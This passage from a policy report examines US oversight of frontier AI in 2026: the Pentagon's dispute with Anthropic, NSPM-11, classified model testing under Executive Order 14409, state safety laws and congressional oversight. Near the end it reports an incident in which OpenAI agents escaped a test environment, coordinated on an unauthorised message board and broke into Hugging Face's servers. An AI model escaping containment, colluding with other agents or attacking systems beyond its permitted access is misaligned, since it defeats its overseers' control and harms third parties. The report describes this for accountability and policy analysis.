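The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

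The dispute could also affect what developers publish. Michael's memorandum treated Anthropic's public statements as evidence that the Pentagon could not trust the company. In a brief to Judge Lin, 38 people who work in AI warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the risks of frontier systems. Nobody has measured such an effect, but a developer that wants military customers now has a reason to keep quiet about tasks it thinks its model is unfit for, and outside evaluators rely on developers for much of that information.

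### NSPM-11

In June 2026, while both lawsuits were pending, President Trump extended much of the Pentagon's position to every national security agency. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block, disable, degrade or "materially modify" any AI system that personnel need for their missions. The phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" comes directly after "materially modify" and may apply only to modification. On that reading, government approval would allow a company to modify a model but not to keep the ability to disable it.

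The ban covers the ability to interfere with a model's use, so a company could violate it without ever interfering. It changes little on isolated networks, where developers have already lost that ability. It matters more when an agency uses a model on the supplier's own servers, because the supplier could block a request or close the account. It is harder to say whether the ban covers a usage policy, which gives the supplier no technical power to stop a use, although a court order enforcing the policy could stop it.

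NSPM-11 does not prevent a developer from seeing how an agency uses its model. An agency could send Anthropic monthly counts of high-risk prompts, or a description of each serious failure, without giving the company any power to interfere. Developers do not receive such reports by default because of secrecy and the agencies' preferences, and agencies could change this without an amendment to the memorandum.

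Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, terminate contracts with companies that "have repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors. The memorandum does not define such a pattern, and most of the policies are instructions to agencies, so a company cannot easily tell what would violate them. Repeatedly disabling models during operations would surely count. Refusing to sell a model for one kind of use might not count, and public criticism should not.

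The government may terminate a contract "for default", which blames the company and can make it liable for the government's extra costs, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing and evaluation, so an agency could continue to evaluate a model whose maker it no longer wanted as a supplier. The agency must report each exception to two White House advisers, but the memorandum does not require it to tell Congress or the public.

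The memorandum gave officials until early September to write a computing plan for national security agencies. The plan should include high-security AI facilities and a range for testing AI on national security tasks, if Congress provides the money. The range could let evaluators observe a model under realistic conditions that a developer cannot reproduce, but the memorandum does not mention access for evaluators from outside government. It also orders the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to develop standard test methods, which officials may publish "where appropriate".

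The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this as a way to give the armed forces the most advanced and reliable systems quickly while ensuring responsible use. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether moving this fast would leave Americans exposed.

### What the repeal of the 2024 memorandum removed

NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, together with its associated guidance. The main loss was the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which applied to AI inside national security systems. The framework:

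- prohibited some uses outright, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons;
- required agencies to assess and realistically test "high-impact" uses, with a review, where practicable, by officials who had not helped to develop the system;
- required agencies to list their high-impact uses every year for the president's national security adviser;
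- required the defence secretary and the head of national intelligence to publish the number of waivers they had granted each year.

Only the last of these gave the public any information directly, and a count of waivers reveals little about any model. Agencies also had to publish any prohibited or high-impact categories they added. The repeal removed internal checks whose records an inspector general or congressional committee could have examined. It did not take access away from outside evaluators, because the reviewers worked inside government. There was little time to see whether those checks worked, because the testing requirements took effect only in April 2025, three months after Trump returned to office.

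The privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 contains no equivalent framework for protecting rights. That is accurate, but NSPM-11 ordered officials to write a new governance policy for national security systems within 90 days and to keep it consistent with the civilian rules where appropriate. It also ordered a classified annex. The new policy could restore many of the old checks, but the public would not know if officials put them in the annex.

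National security agencies must still obey the Constitution and privacy law, test the AI they adopt, and hold commanders accountable for how their units use it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons stays in force, although NSPM-11 ordered an update.

Civilian testing of frontier models also continued. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) had made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for voluntary, unclassified safety tests. It expressly left agencies to evaluate the AI they wanted to use for national security. The institute's successor, CAISI, kept testing models after the repeal, including Kimi K3. Executive Order 14409 deals separately with classified testing.

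### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft had kept some control over how customers used its technology, and its terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after protests by employees, the company announced that a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. In August, The Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud in Europe.

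Microsoft opened a second inquiry after the August report and hired an outside law firm. In September its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The investigators worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, because its privacy commitments kept them from reading the customer's files.

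Microsoft therefore enforced its terms against a military customer, but journalists had found the problem first. The action was also incomplete, since the unit had already moved its data out of Microsoft's European data centres, according to the Guardian, and Microsoft kept other contracts with Israel. Microsoft could act because the service ran on an ordinary commercial cloud, where it had billing records and could switch services off. On an isolated network, it might have had neither the records nor that control. If an American agency depended on a similar AI service for its missions, NSPM-11 would require the agency to ensure that the supplier could not disable it.

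### Claude and the strike in Iran

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump told agencies to stop using Claude. Claude was reportedly still running inside Maven, a Palantir system that helps the military find and choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

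In June The Next Web reported that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike. He said a human makes the final decision, and Fox News reported that the US military gave the same assurance. This does not settle the main safety question, because the person who approves a target may be relying on a faulty summary. If Claude did summarise old records without flagging their age, the commercial version might make the same mistake for a hospital or an insurer, and Anthropic would need to know about it to fix it.

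Amodei's not knowing fits the evidence in the California case that Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts. The Pentagon or its contractors would hold any logs that could settle the matter. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance before the dispute, so a lack of clearance may not have been the obstacle, but its cleared staff would also have needed the Pentagon to decide that they had a need to know. The Pentagon could show them the records of a single strike without giving the company any power over later ones, but it would be giving evidence of a possible error to a company that is suing it.

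## Classified government testing of frontier models

A developer that supplies a model to a military network can no longer see how soldiers use it, but outsiders can still test the version sold to the public. In 2026 the US government began to classify part of its own testing of these commercial models because of what the models could do, not where their computing was located. The government's assessment of a model can be secret if the model is good enough at breaking into computers, even if the company trained it on private land and has never sold anything to the Pentagon.

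Earlier rules were based on how much computing was used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 order made companies report very large training runs, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, relies on a test score instead, so it could cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking but would not cover an enormous one that isn't.

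### How CAISI tested models before June 2026

CAISI began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. It signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and renegotiated both agreements. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. No law required any of the five developers to sign.

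NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions is valuable because a model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, and anyone who later gets past the refusals can use that ability. An outside researcher with an ordinary account cannot easily measure what a model can do without its safeguards.

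Before June, the agreements already allowed testing in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies could take part in the evaluations. The order added a secret standard and put an intelligence agency in charge of it.

Few of the 40 evaluations became public. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Most of the later evaluations that NIST lists are of Chinese models, including several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. CAISI could download those models' weights without anyone's agreement, so these evaluations may not be among the 40. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The public was therefore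 already relying on what the developers and the centre chose to publish about American models.

The centre also has a small budget and unstable leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

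### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary scheme around it. A developer that takes part would go through these steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model".
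2. The government measures the model's cyber abilities with a classified benchmark and compares the result with a threshold.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who receive the model next.
5. The developer releases the model more widely.

The order defines a covered frontier model only by a secret threshold, so a developer cannot tell from public sources whether its model qualifies. The benchmark also covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that gave dangerous help with biology, or that habitually deceived its users, could score low and never become a covered model.

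The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency build the benchmark together, in consultation with several White House officials and NIST. The order gives the "determination" to the NSA's director, but its wording is imprecise. The sentence follows a clause about setting the threshold, so on a literal reading the director decides what the threshold is. Most commentators take it to mean that the director also decides which models cross it. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others, but does not need their consent.

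The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not make clear who decides what is appropriate. A developer that receives a classified score cannot include it in the safety report it publishes with the model, and employees without a clearance may not see it.

The government could have access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, and the partners may get it well before the public does. If a developer plans to give its partners a model on 1 October and put it on public sale on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September. It might also get much less than 30 days, since that is only the upper limit. In an earlier draft of the order, the limit was reportedly 90 days.

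Trusted partners are included to help defenders. A bank or power company that can search its own software with a new model has a chance to repair security holes before criminals have the same tool. The order does not specify how to qualify as a trusted partner.

### A scheme without licensing power

Section 3 does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer may refuse to take part, or take part and then release its model despite the testers' concerns. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under it.

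The clause limits only what officials can do under that section. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for everyone. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit over the testing scheme, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and the government had never before used this authority to control access to an AI model. The government then let a limited set of unnamed trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Also in June, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its new models to partners it had vetted.

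A developer that has just watched a competitor lose its main products in an afternoon may feel less free to decline a voluntary scheme. The two episodes do not prove that anyone was forced into testing, since the export order concerned foreign users and the OpenAI arrangement was an agreement. But they mean that a developer can infer little from the no-licensing clause about what will happen if it declines.

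The Congressional Research Service points to several weaknesses in the scheme. Major developers might not take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the problems. It also warns that although the scheme is meant to improve security, gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems gives attackers a new target.

### The halt on publication

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the details. CAISI would continue to evaluate models and work with other agencies. Some people in the administration thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

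Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and supported the order's aims, but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". His main argument was about security. CAISI's public tests of DeepSeek's models had described serious vulnerabilities, and American businesses could use the findings to avoid unsafe Chinese products, which they could not do if such results were withheld.

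The halt turned out to be partial. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examines a Chinese open-weight model. Its cover is dated 8 July, but it includes a share valuation from 17 July, so it must have come out later. The report compares the model with closed American ones on two hacking tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult hacking puzzles.

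| Model | Developer | ExploitBench, % of possible points | CTF-Archive, % solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2 | 65.6 |

CAISI ran the American models in these tests with some of their safeguards disabled. Readers of a report about a Chinese model could therefore learn how well Mythos attacks software with fewer safeguards, a few weeks after concern about Mythos had helped to stop the reports. This makes it hard to argue that every cyber score must be secret, though the classified benchmark may measure something more sensitive, such as attacks on military equipment.

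The report also contained findings a buyer could use. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack.

NIST's list of later publications includes a joint exercise with the UK's AI Security Institute, a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, and an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in mid-August. The Associated Press therefore overstated the change in November when it reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. However, the only models named in entries since June are Chinese. Customers of American developers have had nothing comparable to the 2024 reports on Claude and o1.

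### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. A White House official confirmed this to reporters two days later but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework is unclassified, but an official told Axios, speaking of unclassified things in general, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

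*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework. On 4 August the White House went through it with staff from selected technology companies. Smaller developers and those with open models were mostly absent, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A start-up planning a model for next spring cannot prepare for the review because it has not seen the terms, which its largest competitors have already read.

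What the public knows of the contents comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court brief, collects the reports:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security. The framework apparently does not define either phrase clearly.
- The government keeps the model in a high-security environment for a 30-day review and logs who uses it.
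- The company's own employees have restricted access during that time.
- Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review.

The limit on employee access could be a sensible precaution against theft, but it could also reduce other safety testing. A developer's safety staff, and any outside evaluators it has invited, do much of their testing in the weeks before release. If "restricted" means that only a few named people may use the model, they could continue that work. If it means something close to a ban, the government would add its own tests but leave other testers less time for theirs.

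Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also report that the review would not apply to open-weight models. They note that open models do not yet match the best American ones, but the gap is short. CAISI judged the hacking skills of GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. An open model with the same skill might therefore appear, unreviewed, within half a year of a closed model crossing the secret threshold. Review before release matters most for open models because no one can recall their weights afterwards.

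In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but would not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

The order also created a clearing house for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. It collects vulnerability reports and decides which flaws need repair first. Details of unrepaired flaws have to stay secret, but the White House also withheld the participating companies' names and terms of participation, which would be much less useful to an attacker.

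### The disclosure suit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. It requested the same information about GOLD EAGLE. It did not ask for the benchmark or the threshold, so there was no need to argue over classified information.

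The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had limited resources and would need more than 20 days. The White House science office told the group to submit its request another way. The Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau had not acknowledged the group's requests by the tenth day, the legal deadline for deciding whether to speed up a request.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked for an injunction that would have required the release of the documents by the end of the month. Judges rarely grant such injunctions in disclosure cases, but they have done so when records would soon lose their value, for example during a census or an impeachment trial. Protect Democracy argued that these documents would also soon lose their value, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and each release may go through the review before outsiders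 can examine its rules.

Outside the court, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked President Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the framework's standards, structure and working procedures. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still released nothing.

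The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but the National Cyber Director's office then refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The exemption for confidential business information might well cover a developer's technical details, but it is harder to apply to a document that the government had already discussed with a group of competing companies.

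The framework therefore remains secret by policy choice. The White House could publish the text at any time without declassifying anything, and could still keep the benchmark secret.

### The British institute and the White House

In September 2026, US officials asked developers to test new models with American agencies before giving them to the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had been testing American models before their release since 2024, sometimes jointly with its US counterpart, CAISI. It has about eight times CAISI's budget and, as part of a different government, provides an outside check on American testing.

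Going second could leave the institute little time to test, because a developer usually has a release date in mind. If American agencies take 30 days and the developer wants to launch a week later, the institute has a week. It could finish its work after the launch, when its findings could still lead to repairs but could no longer delay the release. The wait may be even longer because the order puts the government's window before access for "other trusted partners". The White House has refused to disclose whether any foreign government is a trusted partner, and a British tester that isn't one might have to wait for those partners too.

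There is a reasonable case for the request. Each additional organisation that holds an unreleased model could leak it, and officials would naturally want flaws in American systems repaired before anyone abroad sees how to exploit them. But the British institute has its own security staff and long experience with these models, and two teams testing the same model separately will sometimes find different faults. Officials could have asked for joint testing, as in 2024.

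On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISI, now called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former officials with knowledge of the discussions. Critics feared that political staff might soften or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. Others thought the centre could gain influence and perhaps money, which it needs.

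The centre still formally belongs to the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's task as leading "unclassified evaluations" of risks to national security, including biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. On paper, then, the NSA runs a classified test for one danger and CAISSI runs unclassified tests for several. Staff need no clearance to read an unclassified result, but the label does not commit the centre to publishing it.

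### The government's reasons

Officials have explained little of this in public, so this account of their reasons relies mostly on the order and press reports. The main reason is concern about Anthropic's Mythos model. An early version was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic at first gave the model only to a limited group of organisations that could use it to check their own software. According to Gizmodo, the instruction to CAISI was prompted by worry that models like Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

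Who gets a model first matters a great deal when the model can find flaws faster than people can repair them. This is a strong argument for the 30 days and the trusted partners, but it has little bearing on whether the public may read the framework.

In the critical essay *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) concedes that keeping a benchmark classified stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Published test questions also tend to end up in training data, after which a high score may show only that a model has seen the answers. CAISI already avoided this second problem in some of its tests by keeping the tasks private and publishing the scores.

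Keeping the threshold secret could also prevent developers from training their models to score just under it. But the order allows officials to share assessments with developers, who are best placed to exploit the exact figure. Researchers with no model to sell will usually not have access to it.

The NSA also knows more about breaking into computers than any civilian agency, and in the 1970s it knew about an attack on ciphers that academics did not publish until 1990. A centre with $10 million a year could not match that knowledge. But the NSA could have lent its specialists to CAISI, as agencies were already doing, without taking over the decision.

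### Setting the standard and judging by it

Hickok objects mainly that one intelligence agency helps write the test, decides what counts as failing and applies the result, and that nobody outside can check any of it. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office. Hickok adds that nobody can obtain the benchmark's criteria or results through freedom of information requests. The framework is unclassified, so people can request it, but Protect Democracy's request has not produced the key documents.

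The double role is not unusual in itself. The Food and Drug Administration writes criteria for new medicines and then judges medicines by them. This is tolerable because companies and doctors can read the criteria and a court can review the decision. The order provides neither safeguard. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a similar comparison with banks, where outside auditors need to understand how regulators define a violation. An auditor who checks an AI developer today cannot tell whether its model crossed the government's threshold.

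Unlike a medicines regulator, the NSA also has an interest in using what it judges. It spies on foreign computers, and a model that is good at finding flaws helps it do that. According to press reports in the Anthropic court case, it began deploying Mythos in April, two months before the order put its director in charge of judging such models. An agency that uses a model may be reluctant to find serious fault with it.

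The NSA could instead be biased towards setting the threshold low. Calling a model "covered" gives the government early access without taking the model away from the NSA, so an agency that wants to see "all" models has a reason to cover more of them. Without the threshold or a list of covered models, outsiders cannot tell which incentive is stronger, or whether the agency has resisted both. One proposed remedy is to give the assessments to federally funded research centres, which would have clearances but no intelligence missions of their own.

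A secret standard can also make independent evaluators' work less useful. Protect Democracy points out that evaluators cannot know whether the government already tests for the failures they are studying, or whether the safeguards they recommend conflict with federal requirements. They may spend months repeating work that the NSA has finished, or neglect a danger because they believe the NSA is already addressing it.

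### What developers still publish

Developers can still publish their own findings. The fullest recent example is the 37-page technical report OpenAI issued on 26 August 2026, after its models broke out of a test environment in July and got into Hugging Face's servers. The report reconstructed the incident, explained why the safeguards had failed and set out planned repairs, including isolated test environments and closer monitoring.

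Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis on the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' activity. Roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Protect Democracy observes that the public had two detailed accounts within about six weeks. In the same period, the government would not publish even the procedure for its reviews.

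This comparison makes the developers look slightly better than they should. METR and Redwood could see the transcripts because OpenAI invited them, and the victim of the break-in already knew about it. A company has less reason to be frank about a fault that nobody else has noticed. Developers also choose which tests to describe in their safety reports for new models, and they often design the tests themselves, which makes it hard to compare models from different companies. CAISI's tables were useful partly because the same team had given every model the same tasks.

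Outsiders can close some of that gap once a model is on sale. A university laboratory with enough money can run ExploitBench, a public test, on any commercial model. The developer's safeguards will be on, so the results will probably understate what the model can do. The laboratory will also be testing after release, when criminals can use the model too.

Neither a developer's report nor a university's test can show how the government's review of a model ended. The order gives nobody the power to stop a release, so a developer can ask the NSA about a model, learn that it is over the threshold, hear the testers' objections and release it anyway, and customers could not tell that launch from any other.

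## What state laws, Congress, courts and inspectors can still reach

Even when the NSA's findings about a model are secret, its developer still has to obey state law, and the agencies that use it still answer to Congress, inspectors and the courts.

### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. The Office of Governor Newsom (2025) says the law builds on the state's report on frontier AI, in which Bommasani and colleagues recommended protecting both whistleblowers and outside evaluators. The law protects whistleblowers but gives evaluators no right to test a model.

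SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The ministry's computers at the imaginary data centre, using 100 megawatts, would take about 40 days to do that much computing. The law mainly addresses "catastrophic risk", the risk that one incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

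AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, sets out the main duties. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from their internal use of models.

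Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of California's law. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets a maximum penalty of $3 million for a repeat violation, compared with $1 million in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules (law firm Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final version omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

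Both laws let a developer remove text from its published documents where the developer itself judges this necessary to protect national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

Both laws also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so a lawful air strike planned with a frontier model would not count, however many people it killed. But loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury also counts as a critical safety incident, and that definition does not mention catastrophic risk. If a military copy of a commercial model escaped its operators' control and hurt someone, a literal reading would require the developer to report it, though the developer might never learn of it.

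California's law has an exception that New York's lacks. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The Pentagon's standard clause against releasing contract information could create such a conflict, so a contracting officer who includes it might unintentionally exempt a developer from part of the law. The exception seems to cover only direct contracts, so a developer may not be able to use it if the Pentagon gets the model through a contract with Palantir.

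The public cannot obtain incident reports under either state's records law. It will get anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, from which officials must omit anything that would compromise national security. State officials may not see everything either, because a developer that gave classified details to an official without a clearance could be committing a federal crime.

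### How far federal immunity protects a contractor

Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court has held that states may not tax or regulate the federal government's own operations unless Congress consents. If the Pentagon trained a frontier model itself, neither state could regulate it. New York does not try to, since the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation.

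A federal contractor has much less protection from state law than the government itself. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court's lead opinion concluded that a state law is invalid if it regulates the federal government directly or discriminates against the government or those who deal with it. SB 53 and RAISE do not discriminate, because they apply to a developer whether its customers are military or commercial. Washington State lost a case over discrimination in 2022 because it had written a special compensation law for federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site.

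Courts can still block a general state law if it lets the state overrule a federal decision. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Court held that Arkansas could not require a licence from a contractor building at an Air Force base, because the federal government had already judged the firm fit for the work. New York forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the new office's costs. A developer working on a Pentagon model there could argue that this amounts to a licence requirement. Its case against a duty to report incidents would be weaker, because reporting does not stop federal work.

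A state's power to regulate a data centre also depends on who owns the building. The Court wrote in *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988) that states cannot directly regulate a federally owned facility carrying out a federal function, even if a contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly authorises them to. A developer inside a government-owned data centre therefore has a better claim to immunity than one that owns its building on leased Army land.

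Victims of a faulty product can normally sue under state law. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) protects a military contractor from claims over a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The developer of an off-the-shelf model may not qualify because the Pentagon did not specify the design. The warning requirement gives developers a legal reason to tell the Pentagon about known faults, but not to tell the public.

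### The federal order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order intended to replace state AI laws with a single light federal standard. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and limit some broadband grants for states that have them. The Commerce Department was to include in the list any laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The government could use that First Amendment argument against SB 53 and RAISE.

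The order did not repeal or suspend either law. A president cannot cancel a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides it. SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. Congress could override both, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

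The threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant may still discourage other states from passing similar laws, but it does not give defence contractors a special exemption from existing laws.

### What Congress may see

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their staff do. A member's access to classified information depends mostly on committee assignments. The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the NSA, and the law requires intelligence agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed". The armed services and appropriations committees oversee the Pentagon's special access programmes, which have tighter controls than ordinary classified work. The Pentagon must report on these programmes every year, and it must normally notify the committees at least 30 days before starting a new one. The defence secretary can waive full reporting for the most sensitive programmes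 and brief only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee, eight people in all.

An AI programme could therefore satisfy the law even if almost nobody in Congress knew about it. The eight members may have no cleared aide who understands machine learning, and they cannot ask an outside expert about what they have heard.

Agencies have also obstructed people who were entitled to information. In September 2025 the Pentagon cancelled a classified visit by Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the Maven targeting programme. The activist Laura Loomer had attacked the visit online. The next month Hegseth ordered Pentagon staff to get approval from its legislative affairs office before communicating with Congress. Committees can issue subpoenas, but the executive branch can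 contest them for years. Congress can act faster by withholding money, if enough members agree.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has staff with security clearances and a legal right to most agency records. It can sue for records an agency withholds, but not for those the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence material. In 2008 the head of the GAO told a Senate hearing that GAO auditors had office space at the NSA but did not use it, because Congress was not requesting any work there.

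### The bills of late 2026

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI to consider. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) by the newsletter Transformer.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes furthest towards compulsory outside evaluation. Its July text would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess the very largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A new under secretary would issue the licences and receive incident reports, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026).

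The July text, like the state laws, excludes lawful federal activity. It also defines a frontier developer as an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce, which probably leaves out a model that the Pentagon trains for itself. A company that sells to the Pentagon would still be covered. But because the assessors judge how well a developer reduces catastrophic risk, the company could argue that the military's use of its model is outside their remit.

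The bill is stricter about accidents than the state laws are, because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. It would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Under the state definitions, OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report unless someone was injured or the models had deceived the company in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk.

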